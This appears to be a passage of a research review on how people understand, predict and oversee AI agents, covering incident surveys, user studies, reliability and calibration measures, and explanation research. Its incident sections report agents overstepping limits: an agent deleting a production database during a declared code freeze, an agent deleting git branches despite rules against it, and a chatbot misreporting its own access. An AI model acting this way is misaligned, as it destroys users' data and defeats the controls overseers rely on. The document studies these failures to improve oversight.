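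The cockpit has no real counterpart to open-ended language. The figure that the crew near Strasbourg may have misentered could mean two things, but designers had fixed both meanings in advance. An agent's operator can type "code freeze" and feel that they have set a mode, when they have only added an instruction that the model may or may not follow. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) uses the term "perceived control contract" for the boundary a person relies on when letting an agent continue without asking. People base it on enforced rules, typed requests and the agent's past behavior, and then treat all of these as one boundary.

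Finally, questions about an agent's next action often have no fixed answer, because two runs from the same point may go differently. Questions about what an agent is permitted to do can have fixed answers, like those the experimenters could settle in advance in the Los Angeles simulator study. Agents are easier to study than aircraft in flight in one respect, because an experimenter can often pause an agent, copy its state and let it continue several times.

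### What 695 incidents record

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, published in November 2026, surveys how these gaps lead to harm. Its researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, started with 3,754 records of AI incidents from two public databases. They picked out 950 candidates by product name, tags and titles, checked them against the linked news reports, and kept 695 in which a deployed agent failed in its dealings with people. They then grouped the failures into 12 types, and one incident could count under several.

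Autonomy was coded as low in 453 incidents, where the user was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and high in 242, where the agent continued on its own between the times the user was involved.

| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear source of information | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 |
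| Agent exceeds what the user delegated | 170 | 91 |
| Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | 6 | 54 |
| Failed intervention or handoff | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | 22 | 20 |
| Behaviour drifts over time | 43 | 13 |
| Authority outgrows its original purpose | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 |

Limited visibility means users can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do, which is close to not knowing its state. In one case, a user asked Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent, to tidy a desktop but couldn't see which files it was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

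Only 38 incidents fall under this heading, but this is probably an undercount, because the researchers moved cases in which users could not tell what an agent had access to into the largest group, "exceeds what the user delegated". In one such case, Snapchat's chatbot told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. Asking an AI system about its own state is therefore not a reliable way to learn what that state is.

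The counts cover what journalists and database editors recorded over about ten years, so they don't measure how often these incidents happen. The researchers also checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had passed over and found that 23 qualified, which implies that the search missed more than 200 incidents in all. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the categories seem more reliable than the totals.

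In the best-known case, from July 2025, a company founder using Replit's coding agent had declared a freeze on code and actions and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. The agent ran destructive commands and deleted the company's production database, and the founder found out afterwards. The agent then reported that it had acted "without permission during an active code and action freeze".

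That report suggests the instruction was still in the agent's context, although what an agent writes afterwards is weak evidence of what shaped its action. The founder knew that the freeze had been declared, and the agent's text mentioned it. But the freeze did not remove the agent's write access to the database, so the agent could still delete the data.

The researchers conclude that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends critically on how the agent is deployed, not only on the model. The Replit case is consistent with this, since the same model could not have deleted anything without write access. The general claim is plausible but untested. The incidents involve different products, tasks and years, and the databases don't record how many steps the agent had taken since a person last had input. The researchers propose testing the claim by holding the model and task fixed and varying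 the deployment.

Yan examines fewer cases in more detail, reconstructing 30 episodes from public bug reports about Claude Code and two similar agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In 17 of them, the control existed and worked as built, but the person couldn't see what it covered. One user kept safety rules in a project subfolder, which is a documented feature, but the rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with one particular tool. The agent edited files through the shell instead, so the rules never loaded, and a corrupted file reached the backups before anyone noticed.

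Only three episodes involved a control that failed even though the person had understood it correctly. In one of them, a Gemini CLI user wrote rules against deleting branches, and the tool's listing showed that 14 such rules were active. The agent still deleted a branch on two occasions.

None of the 30 reports describes someone noticing the problem before the action began. The sample would tend to miss such cases, because Yan selected reports with real consequences and a person who stops an agent in time has much less reason to file a bug report.

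### What students and developers say they know

Studies that recruit users avoid some of this selection. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates try OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can handle files, run commands and send messages. The students did five tasks, such as finding a payment deadline and emailing a professor, and rated each from 1 to 5 on several scales.

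Participants' average ratings of how well they understood what the agent would do before it acted ranged from 3.20 for the email to 4.00 for finding the deadline, and the differences between tasks were not statistically significant. Their wish for control varied much more. Their average rating for wanting the agent to ask first was 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for any other task. Trust was also lowest for the email, and all 20 participants objected that the agent had sent it without a preview. In a scheduling task, eight were surprised that the agent had also saved a file to their folder.

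The researchers call the reaction to the email "delegation regret", meaning that users understand what the agent did and accept that it did it well, but would not have let it go ahead without asking. They distinguish this from automation surprise. The saved file is plainly a surprise, but the email is harder to classify. The task was to draft and send it, and one student who had told the agent to send it still thought it should have waited for a review. If students expected the agent to pause, they were wrong about its state and the email was a surprise as well. The ratings can't settle this, because they measure how well students felt they understood the agent, not whether they could have predicted what it would do.

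Even experienced developers may not watch an agent closely. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 of them in July and August 2025. They set limits beforehand, planned with the agent and reviewed its work afterwards, but rarely monitored it while it ran. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." Several treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.

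Some developers also knew little about their own setup. One used the standard agent mode and had hardly looked at the configuration, and another thought a different team had probably chosen the model. Developers noticed problems through rough cues, such as a run that took unusually long. One estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and said it sounded confident even then.

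It may have been reasonable for these developers not to watch their agents, since they mostly gave them small tasks that they could check at the end. Twelve of the 17 also worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. But a later study, *Let the Agent Do It?*, had similar results. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026, then surveyed 115, and found that people understand agents mainly through what they can see and review, such as outputs and logs, and are much less sure about data use and background activity. Like the pilot surveys, though, this method finds only the gaps that people know about.

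### A test that researchers could run now

None of the studies of students and professionals scored what people believed about an agent against what was true at the time. Yan comes closest, by comparing some users' accounts with the source code. A more direct test would adapt the freeze-and-ask method from flight simulators. The experimenter gives an operator a realistic task in a copy of a real working environment, pauses the agent and all its subagents without warning, hides the screen and asks three sets of questions:

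- What is it doing? Which step is it on, what has it changed so far, and what are its subagents working on?
- What may it touch? Could it write to the production database right now? Would it ask before running this script? Does a rule enforce your instruction not to push, or is it only in the conversation?
- What comes next? What is the next thing it will change, and will it stop to ask first?

The experimenter can answer the first set of questions from the action log. For the second set, the experimenter has to try the action in the copied environment and see whether anything stops it. The log is not enough because it records only what the agent did, and the settings page is not enough either, as the Gemini CLI user discovered. For the third set, the experimenter can resume the agent several times from the same saved point. If it runs the tests next in seven out of ten continuations, "it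 will run the tests" is a good answer but not a certain one.

A single total score would hide which questions an operator got wrong. Suppose an operator answers nine out of ten access questions correctly but wrongly believes that the agent can't reach the production database. The operator scores 90% and is still in the position of the Replit founder. A total would also hide the direction of errors. Thinking an agent is freer than it is mostly wastes time, while thinking it is more restricted leads people to leave it unsupervised when they shouldn't.

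Several things could make even separate scores misleading. Agents often spend long stretches reading files, so someone who always answers "it's reading files" could do well at randomly chosen moments. Placing some pauses just before consequential actions would help, and so would adding a comparison group that has read the task description but not watched the run. Hiding the screen is a little unfair, since a real operator can look things up. But leaving it visible would let people answer by making checks they might never make unprompted, so both are worth testing. Questions also direct operators' attention, as they do in a cockpit, so early answers are better evidence than later ones.

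The wording of the questions also matters. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, point out that interviews, prediction tests and comprehension scales rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so their results are hard to compare. They give the example of a user who believes that a coding agent can't read files listed in .gitignore, a list of files for Git to leave out of version control. That user may inadvertently send sensitive data to an outside company. They could still explain correctly what .gitignore is for, so it is more useful to ask them whether the agent can open a listed file that contains passwords.

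## How consistently agents behave, and whether they know when they will fail

If an agent resumed from the same saved point runs the tests seven times out of ten, an operator who always predicts that it will run them is wrong three times out of ten, however well they understand the agent. Researchers therefore have to measure how much the agent's behavior varies before they attribute wrong predictions to the operator.

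### The limit that variation sets on prediction

Suppose an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, and an observer who knows only p must predict whether the next run will succeed. The observer does best by always predicting the more likely outcome, which is correct with probability max(p, 1 − p).

If the observer can give a probability instead, researchers usually score it by squared error, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The average over many forecasts is the Brier score, and lower is better. The best forecast is p, and its expected squared error is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

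| p | Best yes-or-no accuracy | Smallest expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 |

Any other forecast q adds (q − p)² to the error. An operator who says 50% when p is 0.8 therefore scores 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 on average. Learning more about the agent could remove the 0.09, but not the 0.16.

The same split applies across tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives each task its own success probability. In its example, an agent has a 0.2 chance of success on three quarters of its tasks and a 0.8 chance on the rest, so it succeeds 35% of the time overall. An operator who knows only that average and predicts 35% for every task has an expected squared error of 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. An operator who can tell the two kinds of task apart can reduce this to 0.16, the lowest error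 possible from knowing the task alone.

The limit depends on what the observer can see. Someone who watches the first half of a run may notice that it is going badly, and can then make a better forecast than one made at the start. The same arithmetic applies to events other than success, such as whether the agent asks before deleting a file.

### Measuring consistency

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Princeton University, gives the fullest set of measures. It draws on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers treat variation in a system's behaviour as a problem in itself. The measures below run from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed.

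| Measure | Formula | What scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Mean over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)² | Runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Trajectory consistency (distribution) | 1 − mean Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of runs | Runs use the same mix of actions |
| Trajectory consistency (sequence) | 1 − mean normalised edit distance between pairs of runs | Runs take the same actions in the same order |
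| Resource consistency | exp(−mean coefficient of variation) | Runs cost about the same and take about as long |
| Prompt robustness | min(accuracy on reworded tasks ÷ accuracy on the originals, 1) | Rewording a request does no harm |

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two distributions differ. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into another. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

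The first formula starts from the variance of a task's outcomes, p̂(1 − p̂), which is at most 1/4. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), which equals (2p̂ − 1)².

For example, suppose two agents each attempt five tasks five times. Agent A always succeeds on four tasks and always fails on the fifth. Agent B succeeds four times out of five on every task. Both are 80% accurate, but A's outcome consistency is 1 and B's is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. An operator who learns which task A fails can predict every one of its runs. If B's true success rate is 0.8 on every task, nobody can predict its outcomes correctly more than 80% of the time in the long run. In general, if an agent's true outcome consistency is C, even a forecaster who knows the agent's true success rate on every task will have an average squared error of (1 − C)/4.

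Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times, which makes agents look more consistent than they are. If an agent's probability of success on a task, p, is 0.5, its true consistency score is 0. But five runs give all successes or all failures 2 times in 32, which scores 1; a four-to-one split 10 times in 32, which scores 0.36; and a three-to-two split 20 times in 32, which scores 0.04. The average score is therefore 0.2. With K runs, the expected score exceeds the true one by 4p(1 − p)/K, so the overestimate is largest for the tasks on which the agent is least consistent.

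The paper's current version specifies the "biased sample variance" and states no correction for the small number of runs, which inflates the consistency score C on average. With five runs, readers can correct for this by computing (5C − 1)/4, which turns a reported 0.6 into 0.5. The correction doesn't change the order of agents that all had five runs. The formula printed in the February 2026 preprint had a worse fault. It divided each task's variance by p̂(1 − p̂) instead of by the maximum variance, which gives every task with mixed results the same score, whether the agent succeeded once or four times. Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for spotting a mistake in how an earlier preprint stated the calculation.

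### How consistent agents are

The current version covers 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026:

- Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, and the Haiku models of Claude 3.5 and Claude 3
- Google: Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both the Pro and Flash models of Gemini 2.5
- OpenAI: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 (counted twice, with and without medium reasoning), o1, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo

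Each model attempted two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The 165 GAIA questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 of its 50 airline tasks that had passed an independent check for errors. Where possible, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses among possible words, to zero. Results still varied. They attributed this to causes such as rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers, which an operator can't see or control.

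Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. From run to run, the agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order. Most models coped well with simulated tool failures, but some became noticeably less accurate when GPT-4o reworded each request in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of ordinary users. So an operator who has seen a request work can't assume it will work when worded differently.

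Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), however, found that newer models solve the tasks within their reach more often across repeated runs, on every benchmark tested except one about health. The two findings are compatible because a model that always fails a task gets a perfect outcome consistency score of 1. If it improves to solving the task half the time, its score drops to 0.

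More recent models' results still vary a lot from run to run on hard tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 programming tasks, chosen partly because current models found them difficult. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks but in all five runs on only 9. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned full credit at least once on 36 tasks and in all five runs on 15. Opus is therefore the better choice for someone who can run a task several times and check the results, and Astra for someone who needs the first attempt to be right.

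Overall scores hide this variation. Claude Fable 5.1 varied more from run to run on the same task than any other model in that study, yet its total score was the most stable of the seven because the ups and downs cancelled out. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports the same effect. On 50 repeated tasks, the share with varying results ranged from 18% for one model to 46% for another. On a larger set of 87 tasks, the results of the model with the most variation hardly changed between runs for most tasks but changed a lot for about a quarter. That is better for an operator than the same amount of variation spread evenly, since the operator could learn from experience which tasks to watch.

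Variation can be useful. Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time, and that an agent that tries different routes may cope better with obstacles. They reply that people can weight, exclude or reinterpret each measure to suit the use. That seems right for deciding how much variation to accept, but adjusting the measures doesn't make a varied agent easier to predict. An operator who wants varied ideas may therefore still want the agent to change the same files each time.

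### Calibration and discrimination

Even an inconsistent agent would be easier to supervise if it could tell which runs were likely to fail. To test whether agents can do this, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent, after it finished a task, to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded. They scored these ratings in three ways.

Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches actual success. The researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers, and subtract the result from 1. The score is 1 − Σ(n_b/N)|ȳ_b − c̄_b|, where n_b of the N answers fall in bin b, ȳ_b is their success rate and c̄_b is their average confidence.

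Discrimination is the extent to which confidence is higher on successes than on failures. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5. The third measure is 1 minus the Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination.

An agent can be well calibrated but unable to tell its successes from its failures, or the reverse. Suppose an agent succeeds on seven tasks out of ten and reports 70% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help identify which three tasks failed. Another agent with the same record reports 40% after each success and 20% after each failure. Its calibration is poor and its Brier score is worse (0.264 against 0.21), yet an operator who learned that 20% signals failure could identify every failed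 task.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, although most agents remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination also improved on τ-bench, but only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could pick out their failures even modestly well. On GAIA, discrimination stagnated or got worse. Mistakes in a benchmark can distort these scores, because an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Leaving out the 24 faulty tasks in τ-bench improved calibration there.

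Later studies disagree even about whether agents are overconfident or underconfident. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measures to five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, on the task of rerunning the code behind published research. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. Their confidence fell as more of their commands failed, although the number of failed commands was unrelated to success. None of the agents told successes from failures better than chance. In this small group, the more accurate agents were also more consistent, a pattern that did not hold between the smaller and larger models in the earlier study.

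By contrast, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open mathematical problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the score of about 0.09 that a constant estimate of 10.3% would have received. Letting the model choose the problems probably exaggerated the error, since it would tend to pick those it had overrated. Still, its estimates tended to be higher for the problems it went on to resolve.

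In *AgentTime* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overestimated its scores on programming tasks, while Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its own by more than ten percentage points. An operator therefore can't correct agents' estimates with one rule for all of them, such as subtracting 20 points.

### The agent's confidence and the operator's forecast

The "predictability" part of Rabanser and colleagues' framework scores the agent's confidence in its own success, whereas operator predictability, as defined earlier, scores a person's forecast of the agent. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is closer to operator predictability, since it concerns forecasts that an outside predictor, human or machine, can make before the system runs. It describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance of 62.5%. One does worse as roads become more winding and another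 as fog thickens, so a simple rule predicts each of them well, while two others fail in no obvious pattern.

An operator may be able to predict an agent's failures even when the agent's stated confidence is uninformative. Suppose an agent always fails on scanned documents but reports 95% confidence after every task. Its confidence has no discrimination, because it is the same for successes and failures, but an operator who has noticed the pattern can predict these failures perfectly. Studies of human forecasts can test whether people do notice such patterns.

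An agent's confidence rating can improve an operator's forecast only if the agent gives it before the outcome is settled. A rating given at the end can help someone decide which results to check, but it is too late to prevent a harmful action. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines a more useful rating, in which the agent reports at every step the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far.

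Early reports are useful only if they help predict the outcome, and the evidence that they do is weak. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models each estimate the chance that agents built on the same model would succeed at 100 programming tasks. The estimates' discrimination between successes and failures ranged from 0.53 to 0.64 before the run and from 0.51 to 0.58 after it, a difference too small to be sure of. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell slightly more in runs that went on to succeed. An operator who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped many that were going to succeed. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models in physical or simulated surroundings and found that their assessments after the run were more accurate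 than their forecasts before it, though generally still too optimistic.

The operator also needs to know the agent's record. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success before starting each task, then ran each task 32 times. On one task, the large model GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance. GLM succeeded in 26 of its 32 runs and Qwen in none.

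With enough past results, an operator can correct poor calibration. When Kaddour and colleagues statistically rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates after the run, the average calibration gap fell from 0.42 to about 0.01. But this kind of rescaling doesn't change which runs the model rates as more likely to succeed, so it can't repair poor discrimination. Past results can also go out of date. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, advise retesting the affected parts whenever the model, prompt, tools or workflow change.

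Finally, the agent's estimate has to cover the outcome the operator cares about. In the branch deletion, the agent could have been 95% confident that it would clear out the old branches, and been right, without the user having any warning that it would delete the remote ones.

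## How well people predict what an AI system will do

To test how well people can predict an AI system, experimenters show a person some of its behaviour, describe a new case and ask what the system will do. They then run the system and score the answer. The raw score tends to overstate what the person knows, because many cases are easy to guess.

### Skill over a baseline

Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks. Someone who has never seen it can score 80% by predicting success every time. Researchers can allow for this by measuring how far a person improves on such a baseline:

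skill = (A − B) / (1 − B)

Here A is the person's accuracy and B is the baseline's. Perfect prediction scores 1, and matching the baseline scores 0. An operator who is right on 85 of the 100 tasks has a skill of (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25, which means they make a quarter fewer errors than the baseline. An operator who is right on 75 has a skill of −0.25, because the baseline is right on 80.

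For probability forecasts, the equivalent is 1 minus the ratio of the person's Brier score to the baseline's. In the earlier example of an agent that succeeds 35% of the time overall, always forecasting 35% gave an expected Brier score of 0.2275, while forecasting each task's exact chance of success gave 0.16. Even a perfectly informed operator therefore has a skill of 1 − 0.16/0.2275, or about 0.30. Reporting this ceiling alongside the operator's own skill is helpful.

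The choice of baseline also matters. People who beat "it always succeeds" can tell some tasks from others, but they might do that from general knowledge. If they also beat people who have read the same tasks but never seen the agent, they have learned something from watching it. The score becomes unstable when the baseline is nearly perfect. If B is 98%, one more correct answer in 100 raises skill by 0.5.

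### How people generalise from what they have seen

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) started one line of this research with *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They use the term "human generalization function" for how people form a new expectation from the answer they saw. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks including academic subjects, law and reasoning puzzles.

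For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would lead people to change it, and focused on those. BERT's predictions also suggest that people change their estimate more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

A better model can be less useful if people generalise badly about what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good on every question. But a user who decides that it "can do maths" will give it all three kinds, and with equal numbers of each it will get a third of them wrong. If the user gives the first model only arithmetic, it will get everything right. Vafa and colleagues prove that this reversal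 is possible for any two models where the stronger answers everything the weaker can and more, provided that the weaker gets something right and the stronger gets something wrong.

They then compared eight models with people's expectations. For a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569. For a user who needs to be 99% confident that the model is right, because mistakes would have very serious consequences, Alpaca, a much smaller and weaker model, came first with 0.392 and GPT-4 came last with 0.379.

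That result is widely relevant, but the measured difference is small. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out wrong. All eight scores imply that people gave those answers, on average, a little over a 60% chance of being right. BERT also estimated the beliefs in this comparison, and nobody chose when to use a model. So the study shows that a more capable model can do worse where people choose to rely on it, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens with current models.

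Later experiments looked at how people form their expectations. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's different abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) found that people assume whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI. Participants relied heavily on human difficulty to predict ChatGPT's performance on maths problems, even though the two were uncorrelated in that test, and they kept making this mistake after seeing many results.

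People also learn slowly from a system's record. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy on each task was fixed. Participants adjusted their estimates of that accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as they would have under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities. If the evidence justified going from 60% to 70%, they would typically stop at about 65%.

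Their beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. For every ten points higher they rated the AI at the end of a task, they rated it three to four points higher at the start of the following one. Biswas and colleagues think a rational user would start afresh with each task. That standard seems too strict, because a system that is good at one task is often somewhat better at others, but the slow updating is harder to defend.

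Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured reliance instead of forecasts. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts contained errors, all on either the easiest or the hardest diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

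Someone who cared only about expected winnings would bid 50 cents times the chance of success. If participants bid this way, they gave the tool a 54% chance after seeing it succeed nine times out of ten, and a 42% chance after seeing it succeed five times out of ten. These figures are only a rough guide to their beliefs, because participants had to write the prompts themselves and may have disliked risk. Still, their bids changed much less than the tool's record did.

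Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more, since such errors seem stranger, but the difference (23 cents against 25) was not statistically significant. They suggest that people may accept an unfamiliar pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. Participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, which made the pattern easier to spot, but an agent's operator usually sees tasks in whatever order they arrive.

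### Counterfactual simulatability

Operators can also ask a model to explain itself. Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's output on a new input, often after seeing an explanation. Counterfactual simulatability applies this to a changed version of an input that the model has already handled. A typical test has five steps:

1. The experimenter gives the model a question and records its answer and its explanation.
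2. The experimenter prepares a related question, called the counterfactual.
3. An observer sees the original question, the answer and the counterfactual, and predicts how the model will answer the counterfactual.
4. An observer makes the same prediction with the explanation as well.
5. The experimenter puts the counterfactual to the model and compares the accuracy of the two predictions.

Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, give the example of a model that is asked whether dolphins swim and answers yes, explaining that "all aquatic animals swim". An observer would then expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, it is right about starfish, but its explanation has misled the observer about how it would answer.

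One study scored explanations on precision, the share of an observer's inferences that turn out right, and generality, the variety of new cases to which an explanation applies. GPT-4 Turbo's explanations had a precision of 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries but only 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. Annotators produced these scores by checking whether points in the explanation reappeared in the new output, not by predicting the output themselves. The study also had no comparison without explanations, which matters because most people could guess that a news summary will mention the main event.

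### Whether explanations help

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest positive evidence. The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients who might have heart disease. Most cases came from real records, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Five other AI models predicted each tested model's answers with and without its explanation. Explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This is a skill of 0.11 to 0.37 relative to accuracy without explanations, so the best explanations removed about a third of the errors.

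For two models, Mayne and colleagues also estimated the highest score possible given the model's inconsistency. For Qwen3-32B, this ceiling was 0.78 and the measured score was 0.36, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

To test whether a model's explanations contain information specific to that model, the researchers swapped in explanations from other models that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations did better, but by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of skill. For the GPT-5 family, skill was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another's. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another capable model could also provide.

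For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

The predictors in that study were all AI models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations increased their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a skill of about 0.05. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. For an operator, such explanations could be worse than none, since someone who feels more confident may check less.

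Across seven ways of changing the question, the effect of explanations on people's accuracy ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of six, even though, according to the paper's abstract, explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for both people and AI judges. Some participants found the relevant principle in the explanation and applied it correctly, while others abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

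The type of explanation can make a large difference. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini predicted the exact answers of three small open models, with these results:

| Explanation given to the predictor | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |
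| The sentence that most influenced the answer | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| A justification written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| That influential evidence, rewritten fluently by an AI | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| The single most influential word or word fragment | −1.1 to +0.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning improved predictions partly because it contained facts about the passage, such as that it never mentions a certain office. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. The advantage over justifications written after the answer may also be specific to this kind of task. In Hong and Roth's study of yes-or-no questions, both kinds of explanation improved the AI judges' predictions by about the same amount.

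Looking inside a model doesn't necessarily help either. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary prompts and tested what caused them. For example, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the experimenters renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30.

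Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether edits like this would change the behaviour. It predicted no better with three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features than it did from reading the conversation alone. The tools helped in some cases, but this was offset by others where they missed the cause or misled the predictor. The conclusion was the same with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor. The study doesn't contradict Mayne and colleagues, because it tested these tools and not models' own explanations.

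### When AI predictors stand in for people

Most of these results come from AI predictors, which are cheaper than human participants but may be poor substitutes for them. In Hong and Roth's study of 28 people, an AI judge's yes-or-no predictions matched the human ones only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

AI predictors can also score well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues asked AI models to predict how a second model would classify short texts. On several datasets, predictors scored above 0.7 when given only the task and the category names. The second model had misclassified half the test cases, so a predictor that always chose the correct category would have scored 0.5. Scoring 0.7 therefore required correctly predicting at least 40% of the second model's mistakes.

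Hiding the category names created a different problem, because the best "explanation" then only revealed which name belonged to which hidden category, not how the model decides. The researchers recommend including more of the model's errors, using several predictors, and adding a baseline that only reveals the category names. Explanations did give most of the predictors small gains, so the study doesn't show that explanations are useless.

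Mayne and colleagues' predictors could solve the task themselves in both conditions, so that ability can't by itself account for the gain from explanations. But the same ability is a serious problem for any test that reports only final accuracy, including tests with human participants. An operator can often predict an agent's answer by working out the right answer, and will then be wrong exactly when the agent makes a mistake.

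*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests using the behaviour of other models as another demanding baseline. Across nine tests, models' answers to abstract questions about themselves scored an average of 0.04 as predictions of their own behaviour, while the average behaviour of other models scored 0.53. Someone who knows how AI models generally behave may therefore predict a new one fairly well before learning anything specific about it.

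### Success, next actions, side effects and corrections

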